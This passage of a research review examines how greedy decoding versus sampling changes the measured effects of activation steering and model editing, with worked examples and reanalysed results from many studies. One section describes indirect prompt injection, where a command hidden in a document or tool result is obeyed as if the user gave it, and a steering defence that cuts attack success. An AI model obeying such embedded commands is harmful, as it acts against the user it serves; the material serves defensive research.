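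Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a different curve. When they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, expression of the trait usually rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the judges applied different standards. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instructed their judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. Bas and Novak's judge scored each trait from 0 to 100 against its own rubric, and incoherent text is unlikely to score well that way. Bas and Novak also found that coherence and relevance fell steadily as strength increased.

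### When truncation hides a raised token

Top-p and top-k sampling add their own thresholds. In the running example, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excludes "Hmm". If a vector raises the probability of "Hmm" from 5% to 9%, the other tokens still hold 91%, which is enough to reach the cut-off without it. "Hmm" therefore never appears, and the measured effect is zero even though its probability has almost doubled. If the vector raises it to 11%, the others hold only 89%, so top-p keeps all four tokens and "Hmm" opens 11% of replies.

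Truncated sampling therefore resembles greedy decoding for tokens below the cut-off and ordinary sampling for tokens above it. This matters most for rare behaviours, which safety researchers often want to measure. A vector might make a harmful reply several times more likely, yet the reply might never appear under top-p sampling. A developer who later raised p or the temperature would see the behaviour for the first time, even though the vector and its strength had not changed.

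Format rules can hide even more of a steering vector's effect. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes grammar-constrained decoding, which allows only tokens that keep the output valid in a given format, such as JSON. If a vector raises the probability of a token that the format forbids, that token still cannot appear.

### From one token to a whole answer

So far, each answer has consisted of one token. In a longer answer, one changed token can alter all the later predictions. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) distinguishes forking tokens, which redirect the rest of the text, from most tokens, which change only its wording.

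For example, in *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's final activations that makes common tokens more likely, and reduced the activations along it to 65% of their normal size. In one test problem, Aku has invited four friends to a birthday party, and the model must work out how many cookies each child gets if 75 are divided among them. After "There are 4 friends", the unmodified model gave "invited" a probability of 16%, but it wrote a comma instead, left Aku out of the count and answered 18. The intervention made "invited" the most probable token, and the model then counted five children and gave the correct answer, 15.

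The same study shows how such changes can offset each other. With greedy decoding on 1,536 school maths problems, the intervention corrected 66 wrong answers and made 39 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose only from 87.7% to 89.4%, although 105 results changed. The researchers picked the 65% setting after seeing the results, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated, but a random direction of matched size did not reproduce it. Sampling would also change the baseline. On the cookie problem, the unmodified model would write "invited" in about 16% of runs at temperature 1 and could get some of those runs right.

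How far a changed opening matters depends on what usually follows it. Let p be the probability of a particular opening, r₁ the chance of the behaviour after that opening and r₂ its chance after any other. The overall rate is:

B = p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂

If steering changes only the opening, the change in B equals the change in p times (r₁ − r₂). Suppose a vector raises the probability of opening with "Sure" by ten percentage points. If 95% of replies that open with "Sure" contain the rude poem, against 5% of the others, the share of replies with the poem rises by nine points. If the figures are 60% and 50%, it rises by only one point. But steering usually continues throughout the answer, so r₁ and r₂ change as well.

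Refusal is close to the first of these cases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared safety-tuned Llama and Gemma models with their untuned versions and found that the two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of an answer. Even an untuned model is likely to continue safely if its answer begins with words such as "I cannot". *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) treats the opening tokens of a refusal as a trigger that shapes the rest of the reply. For ordinary chat models, the two-token formulas should therefore predict fairly well how refusal rates change with the decoding rule.

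They are a weaker guide for models that reason before they answer, because the first generated token begins the reasoning, not the reply. *First Token Matters* (2026) measured how strongly the activations of such models pointed along a refusal direction. In one model this signal dropped around the first generated token, even for harmless requests, while in another it stayed fairly stable on those requests. A model may also still be able to refuse later in its output. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer could trigger a refusal, and that the internal safety signal there grew stronger as the answer got longer.

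Correct reasoning depends on many tokens, so small changes in their probabilities can compound. Suppose a solution has 50 critical steps and the model samples the right token at each with 99% probability. If one mistake ruins the solution, the model succeeds in 0.99⁵⁰, or 61%, of its attempts. A steering vector that lowers the probability to 98% at every step reduces success to 36%. The success rate under greedy decoding would not change, because the right token is still the most probable at each step. This calculation is pessimistic in one respect, since models sometimes correct their mistakes.

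*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) found a similar pattern without any steering. It measured how accurately the model Phi-4 converted nested expressions into text and back. When the temperature rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on expressions nested five levels deep fell from 34.6% to 12.7%, while accuracy on two-level expressions stayed between 53% and 63%. Deeper expressions probably need more correct choices in a row, which gives sampling more chances to pick a wrong one.

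### Why high strength and high temperature make text incoherent

Stronger steering and a higher temperature both make unsuitable tokens more likely. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, giving more probability to the implausible tokens that *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) calls its "unreliable tail". Strong steering changes the logits themselves, and may raise those of tokens that match the steering vector but don't fit the sentence.

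Strong steering and a high temperature together produce more nonsensical tokens than either does alone. Suppose that at every step the model chooses between one sensible token and one nonsensical token, and that the sensible token's logit is higher by 6. At temperature 1, a 100-token answer contains 0.25 nonsensical tokens on average. If strong steering reduces the logit gap to 4, the average rises to 1.8. Raising the temperature to 1.5 without steering has the same effect, because 6/1.5 = 4. With both changes, the average is 6.5. Greedy decoding picks the sensible token every time in all these cases, so a steering strength can pass a coherence check under greedy decoding and still be too high for sampling.

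Theory suggests that the damage from weak steering starts small but grows quickly with strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, at strengths near zero, steering increases their model's average prediction error on its training data in proportion to the square of the strength. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) gives a similar result for helpfulness, which falls with the square of the vector's length while the desired behaviour increases linearly. Doubling a small strength would then double the benefit and quadruple the damage.

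Experiments agree that stronger steering makes text less coherent, though not always on the exact shape of the decline. Xu and colleagues found that models produced the most coherent and relevant text at steering strengths near zero and got worse as the strength moved away from zero in either direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that applying a vector uniformly at higher strengths made text from the more recent Qwen3.6-27B less predictable and less coherent.

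This is a practical reason to tune steering under the decoding rule that users will get. With the second set of margins above (−3, −2 and +2), greedy decoding shows no effect until the shift exceeds 2, but sampling at temperature 1 shows a 10-point effect at a shift of 1. A researcher who increases the strength until greedy answers change would use more than twice as much steering as that shift of 1 requires and, by the square rule, cause more than four times the damage. Because the margin shift counts as δ/T, a vector tuned at T = 1 has half its effect on the log-odds at T = 2. Doubling the strength to compensate would further damage text that the higher temperature has already made less coherent.

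## Scores taken without free generation

Many steering studies never have to choose a decoding rule, because they don't let the model write. They give it a multiple-choice question, run it once and compare the logits of the possible answers. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, introduced a score for this purpose that later studies adopted, the logit difference. It is the logit margin between two answers:

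m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the answer that does not

Δm = m with steering − m without steering

Earlier work had compared the probabilities of the two answers. Tan and colleagues preferred logits because they expected logits to respond more linearly to changes in the activations.

One question that Braun used offers the model $10 now or $100 after a week. It tests for short-sightedness, so the target answer is the $10, which is option B. Option A is the $100. The prompt ends with an opening bracket, so the next token should be a letter. Suppose the unsteered model gives A a logit of 14 and B a logit of 12, so m = −2. With steering, the logits are 13.5 and 13, so m = −0.5 and Δm = 1.5, a shift towards the $10. Greedy decoding would still pick A, while sampling between the two letters at temperature 1 would pick B 38% of the time instead of 12%.

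Because the answer is a single token, a researcher can calculate the result under any decoding rule from one run of the model. Readers usually can't, because these studies mainly report how much the margins changed and not their values before steering.

The score also leaves out every token except the two letters. If a very strong vector made the model start its answer with a line break instead of either letter, m might not change.

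### How often steering moves the margin the wrong way

Tan and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 sets of questions covering personality traits, attitudes to AI risk, sycophancy and truthfulness. For each set, they measured m at seven steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line, whose slope they call steerability. The slope varied widely between questions in the same set. In several sets it was negative for almost half of the questions, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour it was meant to increase.

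Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the causes, using 36 sets from the same collection and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others at a steering strength of 1. They compared seven kinds of prompt for building the vectors, which differed in whether they contained the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. Averaged over the 36 sets, all seven kinds raised m, and none was clearly the best. But m fell on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the set.

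Braun's thesis covers the same experiments in more detail, so the two works count as one piece of evidence. In the six sets that responded best, m rose by an average of 2.12 to 3.15 and fell on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions. In the six that responded worst, the average change was negative for some kinds of prompt and m fell on about half of the questions, so a vector unrelated to the behaviour would probably do about as well.

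The kind of prompt mattered more for individual questions than for whole sets. Sets that responded well to one kind of vector usually responded well to the others, with correlations often above 0.8. Agreement was much weaker for individual questions, and some pairs of vectors were negatively correlated. A question that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore move the right way with another vector for the same behaviour.

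The answer can stay the same when m falls. If steering lowers a margin from 5 to 4.5, greedy decoding still gives the same answer, and the chance of the target answer under sampling at temperature 1 drops only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The figure of one third includes even small falls like this, so it overstates how often a user would notice the vector backfiring. But it does show that a positive average effect poorly predicts the effect on any one question.

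Braun and colleagues found that the vector had a larger effect and backfired less often on sets where the activation differences within individual pairs of training texts pointed in similar directions. A researcher can check this before generating any text, and so predict which sets will respond well.

Some of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour in the training data, so that the vector would not simply encode "B rather than A", but the models were still easier to steer towards some answer letters than others. Steering worked better towards B on a set about corrigibility (willingness to let people change the model) and towards A on a set about self-awareness. The researchers note that correcting for the unsteered model's own letter preference wouldn't remove this bias either, because the bias is in how much steering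 changes that preference.

### When a vector follows the answer letter

If a vector raises the score of answer C, it may have made the model favour either what C stands for or just the letter C. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by building a vector with one assignment of meanings to letters and testing it with others.

They used NormBank, a dataset that rates behaviour in particular settings as taboo, normal or expected. When they built the vectors, the letter A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Each vector was the mean activation difference between two of these ratings, such as from taboo to expected. They then kept the vectors, layer and steering strength fixed and reassigned the letters. If A now means expected and C means normal, a vector towards "expected" should favour A if it follows the meaning and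 C if it follows the letter.

The table gives average results for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. The scores are changes in log-likelihood margins, which equal changes in logit margins for one-token answers. Gao and colleagues subtracted the effect of random vectors of equal length.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the meaning |
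|---|---|---|
| Taboo / normal / expected (as built) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

*Average shifts on NormBank in the experiment by Gao and colleagues.*

With the original letters, the vectors produce a shift of 4.63, which multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 100. An effect that large would be clear under both greedy decoding and sampling. After each of the five reassignments, the shift towards the original letter remained large, but the shift towards the meaning shrank and in two cases became negative.

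The vectors seem to have pushed somewhat towards the meaning, but much more strongly towards the letter. If a vector affected only letters, raising its target letter and lowering its source letter by equal amounts, the average shift towards the meaning would be zero in the three tests that swap two letters (the second to fourth rows) and minus half the letter shift in the last two. The measured values are all higher than that, most of all when "taboo" kept its letter.

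Gao and colleagues also replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and reordered the options. A vector built to favour C then favoured Z or 3, though less strongly, and did so even when that option was no longer in the third row. They therefore describe the vectors as following the answer's index (first, second or third label), not the letter or its place on the page.

Nearly all of this effect came from a small part of each vector. The researchers identified the directions in the activations that most affected the choice between answer labels, then split each vector into the part along those directions and the remainder. The first part made up 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the index effect, while the remainder kept 1.0%. The effect also nearly vanished when they took the activations at the end of the scenario, before the list of options.

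The result did not hold everywhere. In the tests that also varied the labels and their order, Qwen followed the meaning more than the index. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the average again favoured the index, with Qwen again the exception. On Social Chemistry 101, where the answers are "bad", "ok" and "good", the vectors followed the meaning more under all five reassignments. The vectors of Tan and of Braun should also be less prone to the problem, since both studies randomised the letters during construction. But a gain under one fixed assignment of letters doesn't show whether the vector has changed the model's response to the meaning or to the index, whatever decoding rule is used.

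### From chosen letters to written answers

A multiple-choice score shows that a steering vector shifts the model's preference between two prewritten answers. When the model generates text freely, it may write neither of them.

In an early example from *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama-2-7B-Chat to be corrigible while the system prompt told it never to let a user change it. The user then asked for permission to make its tone more formal. The steered model chose "yes" when the question listed "yes" and "no" as options, but when the same question came without options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". The vector, its strength and the decoding settings were the same both times.

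This is one question with one sampled reply in each format, at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, so another draw might have gone differently. A single reply was misleading in a second example from the same paper, where the researchers steered the model to be short-sighted and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The reply favoured waiting, so the vector appeared to have failed. However, at the token that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, and "shorter" and "short" had another 16% between them. In the unsteered model, none of the most probable tokens was short-sighted. With a top-p of 0.9, only those four tokens remain, and about 59% of draws would give one of the three short-sighted ones.

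Pres and colleagues therefore proposed that evaluations use open-ended contexts close to the intended use and take account of the probabilities the model assigns to text. They also wanted scores that could be compared between behaviours and with the unsteered model. Their test used 50 open-ended questions per behaviour. For each question, GPT-4 wrote one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that opposed it, and the researchers measured how likely each was with and without steering. A good vector should make the first more likely and the second less likely. The vector for short-sightedness made both less likely, and the one for corrigibility had erratic effects. They concluded that some steering methods work less well than earlier reports had suggested.

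That test is closer to real use than a choice between letters, but the model still generates no text. Instead, it predicts each token of text written by GPT-4, a procedure called teacher forcing. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that Llama might never produce such text.

Gao and colleagues let the models generate text freely. They applied published vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to two Llama-2 chat models and had three language models score 918 open-ended answers. On 180 of these answers, the scores had a correlation of 0.93 with those of human raters.

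| Behaviour | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Increase | Increase (+1.60) |
| Refusal | Large increase | No clear change (−0.13) |
| Sycophancy | No increase (−0.48) | Increase (+1.11) |

*Effects of the same published vectors in two kinds of test, from Gao and colleagues. The two columns use different scales.*

The two tests agreed on only one of three behaviours. A researcher who relied on multiple choice would have kept a refusal vector that had no measurable effect on written answers and discarded a sycophancy vector that worked. The comparison used each test's usual steering strengths, which may explain part of the disagreement.

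### Why teacher forcing inflates editing scores

Most tests of model editing also avoid free generation, and here the problem is more serious, because the usual score gives the model part of the answer. An example in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* is an edit meant to make a model say that Watts Humphrey works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose that the edit fails and the model would answer "Harvard University". Under teacher forcing, the test goes like this:

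| Step | Answer so far, as the model reads it | Model's top prediction | Reference token | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing) | "Harvard" | "Massachusetts" | No |
| 2 | "Massachusetts" | "Institute" | "Institute" | Yes |
| 3 | "Massachusetts Institute" | "of" | "of" | Yes |
| 4 | "Massachusetts Institute of" | "Technology" | "Technology" | Yes |

*An invented run of a teacher-forced test, treating each word as one token.*

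The failed edit scores 75%. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", the remaining tokens are easy to guess for any model that has seen the name before, whatever the question was. The test stops at the end of the reference answer, so anything the model would have added doesn't count.

The same paper measured how much credit comes from such guessing by having an unedited Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters freely answer 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard editing dataset. Another model judged that about a third of the answers agreed with the reference. Llama's teacher-forced token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions it got right and 37.6% on those it got wrong. Because the score differs by only three points between facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, the score is a poor measure of whether an edit has taught the model a fact.

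Yang and colleagues tested six editing methods on three models and found that editing success dropped sharply from about 96% when the models wrote their own answers. They used two standard datasets, ZsRE and CounterFact, and QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions they drew from existing question-answering benchmarks. Under their stricter test, the average success rate was 44% on ZsRE, 56% on CounterFact and 39% on QAEdit. Success fell sharply on the older datasets too, so the difficulty of the new questions can't be the main reason for the drop.

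The ranking of the methods also changed. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8b, GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, scored 99.9% on the usual test, and ROME, which rewrites selected weights, scored 98.7%. When the model generated its own answers, GRACE scored 1.8% and ROME scored 69.1%.

To separate the effects of free generation, the added task instructions, the marking and the stopping rule, Yang and colleagues changed them one at a time for five methods on Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Averaging their results over the five methods gives the following:

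| Test | Question alone | With task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 97.1% | 80.5% |
| Model writes its own answer, cut to the reference length | 93.1% | 61.3% |
| Same answers, marked by another model | 90.6% | 54.5% |
| Answer runs until the model stops | 29.8% | 34.4% |

*Average success rates calculated from the results of Yang and colleagues. Each row changes one thing from the row above.*

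Removing teacher forcing alone lowers scores by 4 points when the model is given only the question, and by 19 points when it is also given instructions. The editing methods had used the bare question to make the edit, so with that prompt the model nearly always started correctly and teacher forcing had few errors to correct. Adding instructions made the first token less certain, so those corrections mattered much more. The weakest methods lost the most. With instructions, GRACE fell from 41.2% to 3.6%.

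The stopping rule lowered the average even more, by 61 points, when the model saw only the question. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept going. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another answered that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st" and then added "ends at noon on April 2nd". This doesn't show up under teacher forcing either, because it scores only as many tokens as the reference contains. Some of these edits did change the fact, and a user who saw only the first few words would call them successful. Whether they count as failures depends on what the developer does with the rest of the text.

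All of the written answers came from greedy decoding, so the lower figures still don't describe a model that samples.

### When a score misses damage to other facts

An edit should also leave unrelated facts unchanged, a property called locality or specificity. Researchers usually test this by asking the edited model unrelated questions and comparing its predictions with reference answers, often under teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* examined whether such tests detect damage.

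The researchers made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with MEMIT, a common method with a setting that controls how strongly it protects other knowledge. They varied this setting by a factor of 10,000. On ZsRE, teacher-forced accuracy on unrelated questions stayed between 39.4% and 43.4%, slightly higher than the 38.5% measured before the edits. But the share of unrelated questions on which the model's top next token was the same as before the edits fell from 82.6% with the strongest protection to 29.4% with the weakest.

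Another method, RLedit, gave a more extreme result. After its edits, teacher-forced accuracy was 36.7%, less than two points below the unedited model, yet the top token stayed the same on fewer than 2% of the questions. This is partly because the unedited model did not know most of these facts. If its score comes largely from completing familiar phrases, an edit can change its answers completely and barely change the score.

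The paper proposes comparing the edited model with its unedited version instead of with a reference answer. One measure is the overlap between the two models' k most probable next tokens, and another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. These measures also gave more stable comparisons. When the researchers ranked ten editing methods on two datasets, the average rank correlation between the datasets was 0.10 under the old scores, meaning the rankings were almost unrelated, and 0.82 under the new ones.

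The new measures need no generation either. They use the logits at the end of the question, so they cover only the first token of the answer. With k = 1, the overlap is the share of questions on which greedy decoding would start the answer with the same token with and without steering. The divergence covers the whole distribution, so it also reflects changes that would appear only in sampled answers.

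## The same steered model under greedy decoding and sampling

The most direct test keeps the model, vector, layer and strength fixed, generates text under both greedy decoding and sampling, and compares the two effects. Few steering studies do this, and most of those that do put the result in an appendix. Large effects have mostly persisted when the decoding method changed, although one shrank noticeably. Small effects sometimes seem to change sign, but the experiments are too small to confirm this.

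### Effects that carried over

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, studied indirect prompt injection. In this attack, a document or tool result contains a command, and the model obeys it as if the user had given it. The researchers took the mean activation on prompts where a command is an instruction to follow and subtracted the mean on prompts where the command is only data, such as text to summarise. This gave them a direction d, scaled to length one. They then removed part of the activation along it:

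h′ = h − λ · max(0, h·d − μ) · d

Here μ is the average of h·d on harmless prompts and λ is the strength. The formula does not change an activation if its h·d is at most μ. The sampling test used Qwen-2.5-7B with the edit at layer 24.

| Decoding | Attack success, unsteered | Attack success, steered | Fall | Normal tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0% (40.3–51.7) | 26.0% (21.0–31.0) | 20.0 | 88.3% → 87.0% |
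| T = 0.3, top-p 0.90 | 48.4% (42.7–54.1) | 27.5% (22.4–32.6) | 20.9 | 87.8% → 86.4% |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 52.1% (46.4–57.8) | 29.8% (24.6–35.0) | 22.3 | 86.5% → 85.1% |

*Results from Yu and colleagues on 300 prompts, with 95% intervals in brackets. Falls are in percentage points.*

The intervention prevented about 43% of the successful attacks under all three settings and lowered performance on normal tasks by just over one point. When the researchers repeated their search over layers under each setting, layer 24 was best each time.

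Top-p changed along with the temperature, so the table can't separate their effects. But both changes make sampling looser, so their effects would probably add up rather than cancel out. The middle row is a mild test, because in the earlier invented example, where "Sorry" has a probability of 50%, its settings would still produce "Sorry" about 85% of the time. The last row's settings would produce it 60% of the time, which is a substantial departure from greedy decoding.

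If the steered and unsteered results were independent, each fall would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the true effects could differ from each other by several points. Yu and colleagues also don't say how many answers they sampled per prompt. The sampled rates are probably averages over several answers, because 48.4% of 300 prompts isn't a whole number.

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* tests Qwen3-32B steered towards short-term or long-term options on 100 two-option questions. It reports one run with greedy decoding and five with sampling at temperature 0.8 and no top-p cut-off.

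| Steering strength | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| −128 (towards short-term) | 33.7% | 40.6% ± 1.9 |
| 0 | 76.8% | 74.3% ± 1.8 |
| +128 (towards long-term) | 93.1% | 91.4% ± 1.8 |

*Share of readable answers that chose the long-term option, with steering at layer 44. The margins are two standard errors across the five runs.*

Sampling preserved the ordering of the greedy results, but the gap between the two steered conditions shrank from 59.4 points to 50.8. The paper nevertheless concludes that sampling preserved the "ordering and magnitudes" of the greedy results. All of the shrinkage came from short-term steering, which lowered the share by 43.1 points under greedy decoding and 33.7 under sampling. Long-term steering had a slightly larger effect under sampling, at 17.1 points compared with 16.3.

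The margins reflect only the randomness of sampling, not the choice of questions. They suit this comparison because both decoding rules were tested on the same questions, and the 6.9-point difference at −128 is well outside them. All three shares were closer to 50% under sampling. The two-token model predicts this because sampling sometimes picks the less likely option and greedy decoding never does. Layer 44 also had the largest greedy gap of the seven layers tested. The largest of several results is usually partly due to chance, so a small part of the gap's shrinkage under sampling might have appeared in any re-run.

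The same study asked the model to choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. The score is the ratio of the later sum to the immediate one at which the model has no preference. At layer 40, greedy decoding gave ratios of 8.34, 2.67 and 1.12 for strengths of −128, 0 and +128, and sampling gave 7.84, 3.22 and 1.18. Steering towards the short term, at −128, multiplied the unsteered ratio by 3.1 under greedy decoding and 2.4 under sampling. Much of that difference comes from the unsteered model, whose ratio was about a fifth higher under sampling.

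### A small gain at four temperatures

In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested a method called USteer at four temperatures. Instead of adding a fixed vector, USteer calculates a new direction at each token and moves the model's activations a set distance along it. This direction is the small change that would align the activations more closely with the token currently most likely to come next. The idea is that poor alignment often goes with wrong answers, so better alignment might prevent some of them.

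The sampling test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 1,221 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model wrote a few sentences of reasoning before each answer.

| Temperature | Unsteered accuracy | Steered accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 50.9% | 54.1% | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 50.4% ± 0.5 | 53.6% ± 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.2% ± 0.3 | 52.2% ± 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 47.8% ± 0.3 | 50.4% ± 0.2 | 2.5 |
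| 1.0 | 45.4% ± 0.4 | 48.8% ± 0.3 | 3.3 |

*Results from Liu, Hou and colleagues, rounded. The margins are 95% intervals over five runs with different random seeds.*

The gain appeared at every temperature and varied little between seeds. However, the margins for the sampled results cover only the variation from asking the same questions again. Greedy decoding has no such variation, so the researchers instead estimated how much its accuracy would vary with a different set of questions. That margin was ±2.8 points for both the steered and the unsteered model, too wide for them to claim a statistically significant gain. The same uncertainty applies to the sampled results. A paired analysis, which compares the two models question by question, would probably give a narrower margin for the gain.

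USteer favours the most probable token, which makes sampling more like greedy decoding, and this may explain some of its gain under sampling. At temperature 1.0, it raised the share of steps at which the model picked its most probable token from 77.6% to 81.1%. Lowering the temperature also raises this share, and the unsteered model was more accurate at lower temperatures.

Rough interpolation between the reported temperatures suggests that the unsteered model would pick its top token 81.1% of the time at a temperature of about 0.89, where its accuracy would be about 46.8%. Less randomness would then explain about 1.4 of the 3.3 points gained at temperature 1.0. It can't explain the rest, or any of the gain under greedy decoding, because making the top token more probable doesn't change which token is on top.

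### Inconsistent changes in tense and aspect

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B towards a particular verb tense or aspect. Aspect is the difference between "she drives", "she is driving" and "she has driven". They counted a sentence as a success if it had the target form and was neither incomplete nor repetitive. With greedy decoding on 83 prompts asking for any sentence, tense steering succeeded 94% of the time on Llama and 96% on Qwen, while aspect steering succeeded 66% and 51%.

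The researchers then tried top-p sampling at temperature 0.7 to see whether it would reduce the text degeneration that steering can cause. They report inconsistent effects on both success and degeneration, and give no figures.

This could mean the decoding rule matters for some tasks and not others, but noise could produce the same pattern. If the model writes one sentence for each of 83 prompts and succeeds 66% of the time, sampling randomness alone gives a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The greedy results were also the best from a search over all layers and many steering strengths, so some of them probably benefited from luck that a second run would not repeat, whatever the decoding rule.

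### An apparent change of sign in medical answers

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct a model's mistakes in medical reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MedQA dataset, writing up to 600 tokens before its answer. To build the steering vectors, Liu sampled ten answers to each of 10,178 training questions at temperature 0.8 and sorted the wrong answers by type of mistake. One type, which Liu calls overthinking, is a wrong answer to a question the model gets right in at least six of ten attempts. Each vector is the mean activation of the correct answers minus the mean for one type of mistake. When the model answers a new question, the program applies the vector for the type of mistake that its activations suggest.

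| Temperature | Questions | Unsteered accuracy | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100 | 55.0% | +2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,273 | 65.1% | −0.2 (−2.8 to +2.4) |
| 0.3 | 100 | 60.7% | −2.7 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 56.7% | −1.3 |
| 0.8, majority of three answers | 300 | – | −6.7 (−12.3 to −1.0) |

*Effect of steering on MedQA accuracy in percentage points, from Liu. Brackets show 95% intervals where the paper gives them.*

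Steering's apparent benefit under greedy decoding, in contrast to its apparent harm under sampling, is a net gain of only two questions out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. On the full test set of 1,273 questions, steering corrected about 142 wrong answers and made about 144 right ones wrong, so roughly 22% of the questions switched. If 22 out of 100 questions switch and each is equally likely to go either way, the net change has a standard error of almost 5 points. A vector with no average effect could then easily produce a net change anywhere from −9 to +9 points.

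The results at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7 are a little less noisy, because they probably average three answers per question (60.7% of 100 questions is not a whole number). They are still well within the range that chance would produce. The effect also shows no consistent trend with temperature, since it is more negative at 0.3 than at 0.7.

Only the result at temperature 0.8 has an interval that excludes zero. That run also used a different number of questions and scored the majority of three answers instead of a single one. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, and its wrong answers count together, the majority is correct with probability:

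3p² − 2p³

When p falls from 60% to 50%, the majority score falls from 65% to 50%, a drop of 15 points instead of 10. When p falls from 95% to 85%, the majority score drops by only 5 points. A majority vote can therefore exaggerate or understate an effect, depending on how hard the questions are, so the −6.7 isn't on the same scale as the other rows. Steering also lowered accuracy by 7.9 points in the same run when each answer was counted separately, so the vote did not create the harm.

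The choice of questions may matter as much as the temperature. In another experiment on 300 questions, fixed steering lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, and in a test of when to steer, steering throughout the answer lowered it by 7.0 points. Liu gives 0.1 as the standard temperature for steering tests and mentions no other for these two experiments. It is less clear whether the two used the same vectors as the main test. If they did, the change in accuracy at a single temperature ranged from −0.2 to −8.0 points.

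So there is fair evidence that this steering does harm at temperature 0.8. The evidence that it does more harm there than at 0.1 is borderline, because the 6.5-point gap is only about twice its standard error and answers were scored differently in the two runs. Showing that the effect changes sign would also require a reliable gain under greedy decoding, which no run showed.

Liu's narrower, better-supported conclusion is that a temperature mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason steering failed to help. The vectors came from text sampled at temperature 0.8 and the main test ran at 0.1, but steering still didn't help when the temperatures matched.

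Liu describes generation at temperature 0.1 as nearly deterministic, which is true for most tokens. Dividing the logits by 0.1 makes the gaps between them ten times as large, so if the top two logits differ by 1, the second-best token has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being sampled. If they differ by only 0.05, the chance is 38%. An answer of several hundred tokens can contain a few such near-ties, and unsteered accuracy on the full test set ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs. Some of the answers that steering seemed to correct or spoil would therefore have changed without it.

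*Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found a similar reversal after training changed a model's weights. In self-distillation, a model learns from its own answers, with a copy of itself as the teacher. This raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, averaged over eight answers per problem, by 1.35 points at temperature 0.6 but lowered it by 1.45 at 1.0. The effect on Qwen3-4B-Thinking was larger and nearly the same at both temperatures, with a loss of 9.59 points at 0.6 and 9.27 at 1.0. The small effect reversed mainly because the higher temperature improved the original Qwen3-1.7B by 4.2 points and the trained version by only 1.4. The comparison has no confidence intervals, so this reversal could be noise too.

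### Vectors built from sampled text

Decoding can affect a steering vector before it is used. Liu's vectors come from answers that the model sampled, so they depend on the sampling temperature, unlike a vector built from fixed words, such as the one from "Love" and "Hate".

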